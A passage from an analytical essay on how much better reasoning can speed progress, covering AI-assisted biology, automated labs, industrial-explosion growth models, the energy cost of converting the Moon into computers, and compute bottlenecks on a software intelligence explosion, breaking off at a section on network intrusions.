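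So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers therefore also pooled the separate tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have more than doubled the novices' chances or somewhat reduced them.

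Manual skill was plausibly the bottleneck, since a novice can understand a correct explanation and still spoil the sample. But the models might also have given poor advice, or the novices might not have known what to ask. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably better at many other tasks. Nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models, so the result shouldn't be treated as an estimate of how much current systems can help a beginner.

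### The enzyme that two groups found

For experienced researchers, the scarce resource may instead be attention. Anthropic set up a biology research group in spring 2026 to see whether general AI models could speed up discoveries like CRISPR, and decided it needed its own laboratory to do so. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the first result.

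In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe how they asked Claude agents to search 1.9 billion protein clusters for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Ordinary software sorts such data by features chosen in advance, so it misses other kinds of oddities, and no human expert has time to read it all. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look.

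One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a long row of repeated DNA next to genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, but nobody knows what it does. Human scientists carried out all the experiments. The results so far suggest that the repeats produce several separate short RNAs, but don't yet show whether the reverse transcriptase uses them.

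Within days, Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed Anthropic's claim that its AI had made the discovery independently. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work (*Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026).

The dispute is about where the information came from. If the team's conversations influenced the model, for example through its training, the result drew on the team's research, which Claude may have partly repeated. If they didn't, Claude matched a specialist team's finding in a day using public data.

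Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that the agent didn't simply recall the answer. Their session records show it examining the DNA directly and recognising the odd repeats, and they traced this recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This doesn't show why the agent found that candidate worth pursuing, and all six researchers work for Anthropic. A fairer test would give the same search to a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team first discussed its work with Claude. Anthropic could also search its training data for those conversations and let an outsider check.

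Some of the information certainly came from other people. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out that a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described one of these enzymes and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims that the agents were the first to notice the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the neighbouring gene. The agents would also have had nothing to search if laboratories had not sequenced the viruses.

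Even by Anthropic's account, the agents' main advantage was how much they could read. If all 950 ran for the full 21 hours, they did about 20,000 hours of work to make a selection that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times. No single agent needed to reason better than the expert. A good part of the gain came from volume and speed, much as it did for the chatbots that out-argued champion debaters by writing more.

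### Buying experiments

An agent that lacks measurements can sometimes buy them. In an automated laboratory, robots mix, grow and measure samples on instructions from a computer, so an agent without hands can have a molecule made and get the test results back. Adaptyv Bio, a company that sells protein tests, expects the next phase of AI in biology to be a loop in which an AI designs thousands of molecules, an automated laboratory tests them and the AI learns from the results. The company has a commercial interest in that forecast, but parts of the loop already work.

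In 2026, Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* says that Anthropic published the results itself but two outside laboratories did the tests.

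A success rate like that shows how far reasoning and laboratory capacity can replace each other. If a fraction p of designs work, independently of one another, the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of designs that work | Designs to test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 90% | 2 |

A designer with a 20% success rate can manage with a small laboratory. A much worse designer can get the same result by testing 299 designs, and if robots make tests cheap, the difference hardly matters. For the target where every design failed, more tests might help or the approach might be wrong, and we can't tell which from the failures alone. Attaching to a target in a test is only the start of developing a medicine, as the later rows of rentosertib's timeline show.

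In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which the language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing the protein by 40%. That is about 6,000 mixtures per round, far more than a person could prepare by hand, but the rounds still had to happen one after another. The method suits problems where a test is cheap and quick and the goal is a number that a machine can measure.

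Robots can also produce results faster than anyone can interpret them correctly. In 2023 the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. The A-Lab's software had misread many of the measurements, and some of the materials it had identified correctly were already known. Better reasoning would have helped, because the information was available and the software misinterpreted it.

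Somebody also has to own the laboratory, stock it and agree to run the experiment. Anthropic's human scientists still do its laboratory work, although Hindustan Times reports that Amodei didn't rule out letting Claude operate the equipment one day, with safeguards. Claude would then no longer have to wait for people to set up experiments. It would still have to wait two weeks for cells that take that long to grow, unless Claude or somebody else found a quicker test that gave the same answer.

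## Turning the Moon into computers

The commenter who gave the tall-candidate example also discussed a scenario that people who write about superintelligence sometimes imagine, in which it turns the Moon into *computronium*, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. According to the commenter, we already know how to do this in principle, because physicists can turn one element into another and engineers can make processors out of semiconductors. But nobody has machines that turn rock into silicon in bulk or the energy to run them, and moving materials between planets and moons takes time.

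The commenter accepted that undiscovered physics might offer a faster method, but only after more experiments. Minds better than ours might save decades, but the commenter thought claims that the job could be done in days or hours were closer to mysticism than to risk analysis.

One part of the example is wrong, because nobody would have to turn other elements into silicon. Rock that astronauts brought back from the Moon is about 45% silicon dioxide, so silicon makes up about a fifth of its mass. Getting the silicon out means breaking its bonds with oxygen, which takes roughly a millionth as much energy per atom as a nuclear reaction involves. Mines, smelters and chip factories already do this kind of work on Earth, but none operate on the Moon, and their combined capacity is far too small to convert it into computers.

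### Twenty-eight doublings

Most of the Moon's rock lies deep inside it, so using all of it means lifting it away against the Moon's own gravity. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, that takes

E = 3GM² / 5R ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules

The world uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, so the job would take about 200 million years at today's rate. To finish in one year, industry would need about 200 million times as much power, which is slightly less than 28 doublings.

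*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, from a 2026 series by the physicist Damon Binder, puts the energy needed to make silicon power switches at 66 million joules per kilogram. At that rate, turning all the Moon's silicon into devices would take about eight times as much energy as lifting the rock. Processors are harder to make, so the last row of the table uses an assumed figure 100 times as high.

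| Job | Years at today's world power | Doublings needed to do it in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Make switches from the top metre of the Moon's soil | 1,300 | 10 |
| Take the whole Moon apart | 200 million | 28 |
| Take it apart and make switches | 1.7 billion | 31 |
| Take it apart and make processors | 150 billion | 37 |

Even an enormous increase in energy adds only a few doublings, just as a large increase in precision added only a few predictable pinball bounces. An agent that only wanted a great deal of computing could also convert just the top metre of the Moon.

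World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. At that pace, 28 doublings would take about 530 years, compared with 28 years at one doubling a year. Energy use has grown more slowly than output.

Either figure assumes that growth could continue for that long. By one rough estimate, the world economy has grown between ten-thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold in the last 10,000 years, which is only 13 to 17 doublings. Binder also calculates that solar panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts. Industry would reach that after about eight doublings, so most of the other 20 would have to happen in space. The Sun provides enough energy for this, since taking the Moon apart in a year requires only about a hundred-thousandth of its output. But nobody has data on how fast factories in space could multiply.

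### Factories that build factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages in which AI might speed up physical production. In the first, AI systems watch human workers through phones or other sensors and tell them what to do. Forethought guesses that this could raise output about tenfold: more productive workers could double it, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots, doubling their number about once a year. In the third, molecular machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

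The one-year doubling time comes from two rough estimates. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 of value in 2022 for every $5.4 of physical capital, so factories that made only more factories might double in about two years. Forethought thinks that better direction by AI could cut this to between six months and a year. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. But the factories that make the robots usually take a year or two to build, and building them in weeks would cost far more. Allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour also gives a doubling time of about a year.

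In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder starts from American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. He replaces the workers with robots and computers, then calculates how fast all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made. Output would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if people consumed half of it.

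Binder gets this result without assuming new technology or superintelligence. Today an extra factory is of little use without people to staff it, but factories that could make robot workers as well as machines would not have this limit. The robots would need only the judgement of an ordinary competent worker, so most of the fall from 19 years to one comes from being able to copy labour. Reasoning ability beyond the human level contributes little, except perhaps in inventing the AI that controls the robots.

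Growth would also start more slowly than this, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

### Copper, chips and customers

An economy that doubled every year would run short of oil. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that building the machinery for an economy four times as large would largely exhaust oil reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearer two years. Metals look like less of a problem. The copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large, each tonne of copper might require 3.3 times as much mining equipment. But mining accounts for only about 1% of output, and aluminium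 can replace copper in most wiring.

One commenter on that analysis thought chip factories were a likelier bottleneck, because they have a very complex supply chain with long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that manufacturers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity, though he said he hadn't studied the sector in detail. But a small share of costs doesn't rule out a bottleneck, because it reflects what people pay for an input when they can get it, and a production line can stop for lack of even a cheap part.

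Another commenter asked who would want all this output: "who is buying a car every other day?" Someone answered that automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling whether or not the natives wanted the products. The questioner had assumed that humans would stay in control. Others replied that even then, the owners might race one another for weapons or try to remake the world to suit an ideology. The questioner thought these scenarios were very specific and not what people usually mean when they predict that the economy will double every month.

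Competition gives owners a reason to reinvest. Suppose two countries start out equal, with machinery that could double in about ten months if they reinvested everything it made. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the output of the second after two years. But a country in that race would build whatever helped it win, and taking the Moon apart would hardly help. An agent that wanted to turn the Moon into computers would have to own the machines or persuade their owners, and calculating the required energy more accurately wouldn't accomplish either.

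### How much faster better designs could go

If enough machines already exist and their owners agree, a better reasoner could still shorten the doubling time by designing better machines. The benefit depends on how long each machine takes to build. Suppose each unit of machinery makes *a* units of new machinery a year, and each new unit starts work after a delay of L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

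g = a · e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is (ln 2)/g.

| New machinery per unit per year (a) | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |
| 100 | 2.5 days | 44 days |

Machines that are 100 times as productive double 100 times as fast without a delay, but only about eight times as fast with a six-month delay. Better planning can also shorten the delay by reducing paperwork and idle time, but it can't remove the time concrete needs to set.

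*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* tests some of these improvements, using only methods that people have already used somewhere. Removing offices and other things that exist for human workers helps. So does building cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. Some old methods also become worthwhile again when robots are cheap. For example, a steel mill from 1947 employed many more people but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. Bringing every factory closer to the standard of the best-managed ones, perhaps the change that depends most on good reasoning, has only a modest effect. Together, the changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

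To go much further, people would need new technology, and energy then sets a limit. A solar panel that takes 100 million joules to make and produces 10 million joules a day needs ten days to repay its energy. The *energy payback time*, T, limits how fast an economy that runs on such panels can grow:

g ≤ 1/T

T is around a year for today's energy sources. Binder designed a system around plastic-film panels that last only one year. With batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. When he included the factories and the delays, the shortest doubling time was between about ten days and a month.

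Some of the remaining energy use is already close to a physical minimum. The best iron and aluminium plants use at most about twice the energy that thermodynamics requires, so no agent, however intelligent, could cut their energy use by more than about half. Other sectors might also be slower than energy, especially robot and chip manufacturing, but Binder says these are harder to work out from first principles.

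| What limits growth | Doubling time | Time for 28 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Human workers, as from 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 530 years |
| Automated industry that reinvests half its output | 20 months | 47 years |
| Automated industry that reinvests everything | 1 year | 28 years |
| The same, with methods chosen for cheap labour | 4 to 8 months | 9 to 19 years |
| Energy alone, with the system designed for fast copying | 10 days to a month | 9 months to 2.3 years |

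An economy could move down the table as it grew. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, and no doubling can take less than two weeks. The first three would then take three years, the next three 18 months, and all 28 a little over six years. Forethought bases its range on how costs have fallen as industries produced more, so some of the acceleration would come from practice as well as thinking. The first three doublings would take about half of the total time, and they depend mostly on machines that people already know how to build.

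### Two models of growth

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who writes about the long-term future, describes the wider disagreement with two models. In the first, human thinking is by far the main bottleneck on technology and the economy. Once machines surpass people at enough kinds of thinking, the economy starts to double in months or weeks. In the second, thinking is one important bottleneck among many, including energy, manufacturing and instruments, so growth continues roughly as before. Vinding favours the second model.

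He argues that human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, and in some groups may have shrunk by more than a tenth, while technology has changed beyond recognition, so the change must have come largely from tools and shared culture. This is good evidence that raw intelligence isn't sufficient. But it doesn't show what greater intelligence would have added, since nobody has seen a society of much better reasoners with Stone Age tools. There are also thousands of times more people now to come up with ideas.

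Vinding's other main argument is that computers have beaten people at arithmetic and memory since about 1950 and have taken over more and more mental work, yet economic growth has slowed. The world economy grew by over 5% a year in the 1960s and about 3% in the 2010s. If thinking were the main bottleneck, he argues, growth should have sped up. A defender of the first model can reply that machines don't yet surpass people at the skills that matter, perhaps planning or programming. Vinding takes this seriously but doubts that such skills would speed up hardware production much, because it depends on the hardware already in place. Many electric motors and pumps are already about 90% efficient, which leaves little room to make them more efficient.

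Binder's result fits neither model well. He agrees with Vinding that physical machinery limits growth, but concludes that the machinery can double in about a year once robots can do the work. The slowdown since the 1960s is weak evidence against this, because every earlier machine still needed people somewhere in the process. Much of the gain doesn't require full automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and output could grow about 20-fold before labour ran short again. That is only between four and five doublings, so somebody would have to automate the last tasks well before industry was ready for the Moon.

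### Machines that build with molecules

Some people expect a superintelligence to avoid the slow early doublings by skipping ordinary factories and using molecular manufacturing, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined tiny machines that hold reactive molecules in position and join them, building a huge range of structures, including more machines. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a factory, possibly small enough to fit on a desk, that would turn natural gas or acetylene into precise diamond-like products.

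Many such machines would be needed. A millionth of a gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, so one arm placing an atom every second would take about 1.6 billion years to build that much. The usual proposal is that the machines would first copy themselves.

Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself quickly. Some bacteria double in hours. Forethought adds that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that control fairly complicated behaviour. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses a case for industry doubling weekly.

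But fast copying doesn't keep growth fast for long. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kg, so if one doubled every hour, its descendants would have as much mass as the Moon in a little over five days. Bacteria have lived on Earth for more than three billion years, and they have always run out of food or room first. Binder adds that even the fastest-growing algae can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Molecular machines that did these things would need batteries and power lines with much the same physical limits as ours, so he expects them to take weeks to double as well. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if they could do everything locally.

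Cells also work very differently from the machines Drexler proposed. Their parts are mostly floppy molecules that meet at random in water, while diamond-like parts would be stiff and need guiding into place. The chemist Richard Smalley raised a related objection in 2003, which *Grey goo is unlikely* repeats. He argued that to make two molecules react in exactly the right way, a machine has to control many of the surrounding atoms at once, which requires something very like an enzyme. Drexler answered that his machines would guide whole reactive molecules and wouldn't have to grip every atom. Smalley's objection therefore doesn't rule out the whole approach, but Drexler's answer doesn't supply a working machine.

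The experimental evidence is limited. Researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms in 1989, and later groups swapped individual atoms on surfaces of tin and silicon. But xenon atoms only rest on a surface, while building diamond requires forming strong carbon bonds in chosen places. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a diamond-building machine that can copy itself.

The computational physicist who wrote about the falling apple reviewed this work in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), with advice on the experiments from Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham. titotal was sceptical that an AI could invent such machines quickly, but applied this judgement only to one proposed technology, not to AI risk as a whole. An AI could help by simulating small groups of atoms and choosing which reactions to try. But it would still have to build the first tools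 with today's equipment, then use them to make better ones, and each round of experiments would depend on the last.

The Moon is also a poor place for a diamond-based factory because its soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon. The machines would have to import carbon or use a different main ingredient. However small or well designed they were, lifting the rock would still take 1.2 × 10²⁹ joules, because that figure depends only on the Moon's mass and size.

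## AI systems doing AI research

An AI system consists mostly of software, which it might rewrite in seconds without heavy machinery. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In the strongest version of this claim, a system of roughly human ability becomes vastly more capable within days or hours.

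The main objection is that AI research is experimental. Researchers seldom know whether a change will help until they train one model with it and one without it. Each experiment uses computer chips for hours or weeks, no matter how quickly someone thought of it. More chips require more factories and power stations, which take far longer than days to build, so the fast version of the claim can assume only the chips that already exist. Writers call this version a *software intelligence explosion*.

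### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a rapid intelligence explosion should be considered unlikely without much stronger evidence for it. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (Harris, 2024) sets out his reasons. One is that the easiest discoveries come first. Hardware capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by one estimate research effort was only an eighteenth as productive by the end. Another is that exponential growth in hardware has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather prediction, even though the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972. Thorstad also expects that if any essential part of the process is hard to speed up, it will hold back the rest.

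Thorstad rejects the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this shows the relationship holding at one point in history, whereas an intelligence explosion requires it to hold at every stage. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the first computer, so Chalmers is treating design ability and intelligence as the same thing.

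In the discussion below Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla replied that standard growth models predict acceleration even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most work and output can pay for more AI workers. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns don't settle the matter, but said he wanted a positive argument strong enough to outweigh them. Sevilla's models also don't support the fastest version of the claim, because more AI workers generally need more chips.

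Another commenter argued that the inputs to AI research can replace one another. If researchers run short of data, they can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use computing power to generate more. If better algorithms are hard to find, they can train larger models. This seems true of AI companies today, but two of the three remedies use more computing power. When the number of chips is fixed, the main substitute left is thinking, which might let researchers run fewer experiments by choosing them better.

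### A formula for substitution

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another:

output = (a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here output is the speed of progress in AI software, L is the amount of research thinking and K is computing power. The weight a sets how much each input matters, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the weights are equal and L, K and output all start at 1, then L grows while K stays fixed.

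If ρ is −0.2, 100,000 times as much thinking makes L^ρ equal to 0.1. Output is then (0.05 + 0.5)^(−5), or about 20. With unlimited thinking, the first term falls to zero and output is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so progress can never be more than 32 times as fast as at the start.

| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
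| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no cap |

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^a · K^(1−a). There is no cap at this value or at positive ρ. The rows hardly differ in the first column, so a modest increase in thinking speeds up progress by about the same amount with or without a cap.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines such an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. By a common estimate, software efficiency has tripled every year, and at that pace a 100,000-fold gain would take about ten and a half years. Progress 32 times faster would shorten that to about four months. Shortening it to a day would require progress about 3,800 times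 faster, which the formula allows only if ρ is above about −0.08. Both speed-ups are calculated on the assumption that ideas don't get harder to find, so the real requirements would be higher.

### Estimating how well thinking substitutes

According to a Forethought note, estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The estimate for American manufacturing is about −0.4, which would cap progress at six times its current speed. The note suggests that these figures exaggerate the limit for AI research.

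Existing estimates of how easily labour can substitute for capital may not apply to an intelligence explosion, partly because the studies behind them cover situations where the ratio of labour to capital differs by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it many thousandfold. Substitution also looks easier in estimates over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have plenty of. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in this way within days.

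The studies also count workers without measuring whether they get smarter. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best employee rather than the median one, and their median answer was six times. This directly concerns the value of better reasoning, but the sample is small and the answers are guesses.

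Better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic can reply that progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, which need more computing power as those models grow. Forethought answers that progress hasn't slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments. But AI companies also hired many more researchers in those years, which may have made up for the decline.

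The author thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and puts the chance of an explosion despite limited computing power at 10–40%. The author bases this partly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a cap below ten times is implausible.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If they replace each other easily, a company should buy far more computing power per researcher when the price of computing power falls relative to wages. The companies did, and the first estimate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no cap.

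In their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. That suggests researchers' work can hardly substitute for experiments, in which case unlimited thinking would add almost nothing.

The data can't show which estimate is right. There were only 27 observations, and the researchers had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because it determines how many large experiments a company could run.

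### Speed-ups inside the laboratories

More recent evidence comes mostly from AI companies' own measurements. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that, on one task, Claude made a piece of model-training code run about 52 times faster. Yet in September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document about the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of overall progress attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), says the card put the overall speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

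METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, which at the central estimate would mean that AI alone sped up progress by at least about 1.5 times.

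METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

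Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the doubling threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model didn't meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain.

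None of this shows what would happen with a fixed number of chips, because the companies were adding chips throughout. A twofold speed-up is also weak evidence about ρ. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, total thinking would be 6.7 times what the humans supply. The formula then gives a speed-up of 2.2 times at ρ = −0.4, where the cap is six, and 2.6 times at ρ = 0, where there is no cap. The measurements are too rough to distinguish between these two cases.

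### Fifty-two times on one step

A large gain on one task and a small gain overall are compatible for the same reason that a biologist who thinks instantly still has to wait for cells to grow. If a step takes up a fraction f of research time and becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a faster component would speed up a computer.

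| Share of research time spent on the step | Overall speed-up if the step becomes 52 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times |
| 98% | 26 times |

A 52-fold speed-up would double overall progress only if it applied to slightly more than half of all research time. Speeding up one piece of code may affect a much smaller share. AI can also write much of a company's code without speeding up research to a similar degree. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase, but researchers also have to decide what to try, then wait for results.

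The table also shows why a small overall gain now doesn't rule out a large one later, since extending the same speed-up from 90% of the work to 98% triples the overall gain. Companies could also remove the delay of waiting for people. Anthropic says Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time idle until a human responds. Without that wait, a session would take a fifth as long, though any experiments it started would still take their usual time.

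There is also a limit to how efficient code can be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, and they expect this to cause "growth spurts" that stall when other parts of the process become the bottleneck.

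### Choosing better experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that thinking can replace computing power. It gave AI models and human experts eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran them all. The budget was 40 hours on one chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each task.

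Claude Opus 5.5 reached a score comparable to the best human attempt's using less than half the chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn express this as a multiplier of 2.3 on computing power (interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

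So better judgement can replace a good deal of experimentation, at least on small tasks with quick feedback. But the budget didn't count the computing power the models used to think. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between thinking and experiments, so it would save less than the multiplier suggests.

There may be fewer ways to save on large training runs. *No Second Run* (2026) describes self-improvement as a loop in which a system proposes a change, runs it, measures the result and updates itself. A company can't repeat a full-length run of its largest model just to compare two versions. It wants the run to produce a model that will improve a lot with further training, which is hard to measure reliably. *No Second Run* proposes using the loop on smaller problems, such as finding faults in the code or the data. Better reasoning would help to predict from small experiments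 what a large run will do, but some changes may behave differently at full size.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

An AI that speeds up research won't necessarily start an intelligence explosion, because the next improvement may be harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. With training compute fixed, raising the score by one point takes software that is about 15% more efficient. They assume that research productivity must also rise by about 15% per point to keep finding these efficiency gains at the same pace. Progress can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

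Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when there was little clear evidence of any benefit, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), whereas 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is probably too high, and they concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also think the feedback has been getting stronger, which an average over 16 points would hide.

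Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating all research thinking as one quantity. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per chip on those tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only the share grows, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and if only the work per chip grows, the tasks that still need people limit progress.

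On past trends, the share of research tasks AI can do seems to be growing fast enough for an explosion, but the growth in work per chip is a close call. Each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of two needed to sustain the next doubling. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.4 to 5.7. An explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he warns that this isn't the probability of one. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so a company whose AI met both conditions could still run out of chips to test its ideas.

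## Break-ins over computer networks

Someone trying to break into a computer can often test an idea in seconds, whereas testing one in AI research can tie up thousands of chips for weeks. Several limits from the earlier cases are weak here, so better reasoning probably makes an unusually large difference.

Much software is free to download, so an attacker can often search an exact copy of the target's software for flaws for as long as they like. A weather forecaster never has an exact copy of the atmosphere to experiment on. An attack that works on the copied software will usually work on another computer with the same version and settings. The attacker still has to find out which version and settings the target uses, and some of that may be visible only from inside.

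Attempts to break in are also quick. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 attempts, each depending on the result of the last. At ten seconds each, they take less than three hours. A biologist running 1,000 experiments in sequence, who had to wait two weeks for cells to grow in each one, would need about 38 years. The attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt worked, while a political campaign gets one result on election day and can't tell which leaflet mattered.

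The actions in a network break-in are text and code, which language models already produce. An AI that works out the right command can issue it without the manual skill that the laboratory novices may have lacked.

Even the most intelligent attacker can't break into a target that has no exploitable flaws. But experts keep finding serious flaws in programs that people have relied on for decades, which suggests that a more intelligent attacker could find many more.

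### A simulated company network

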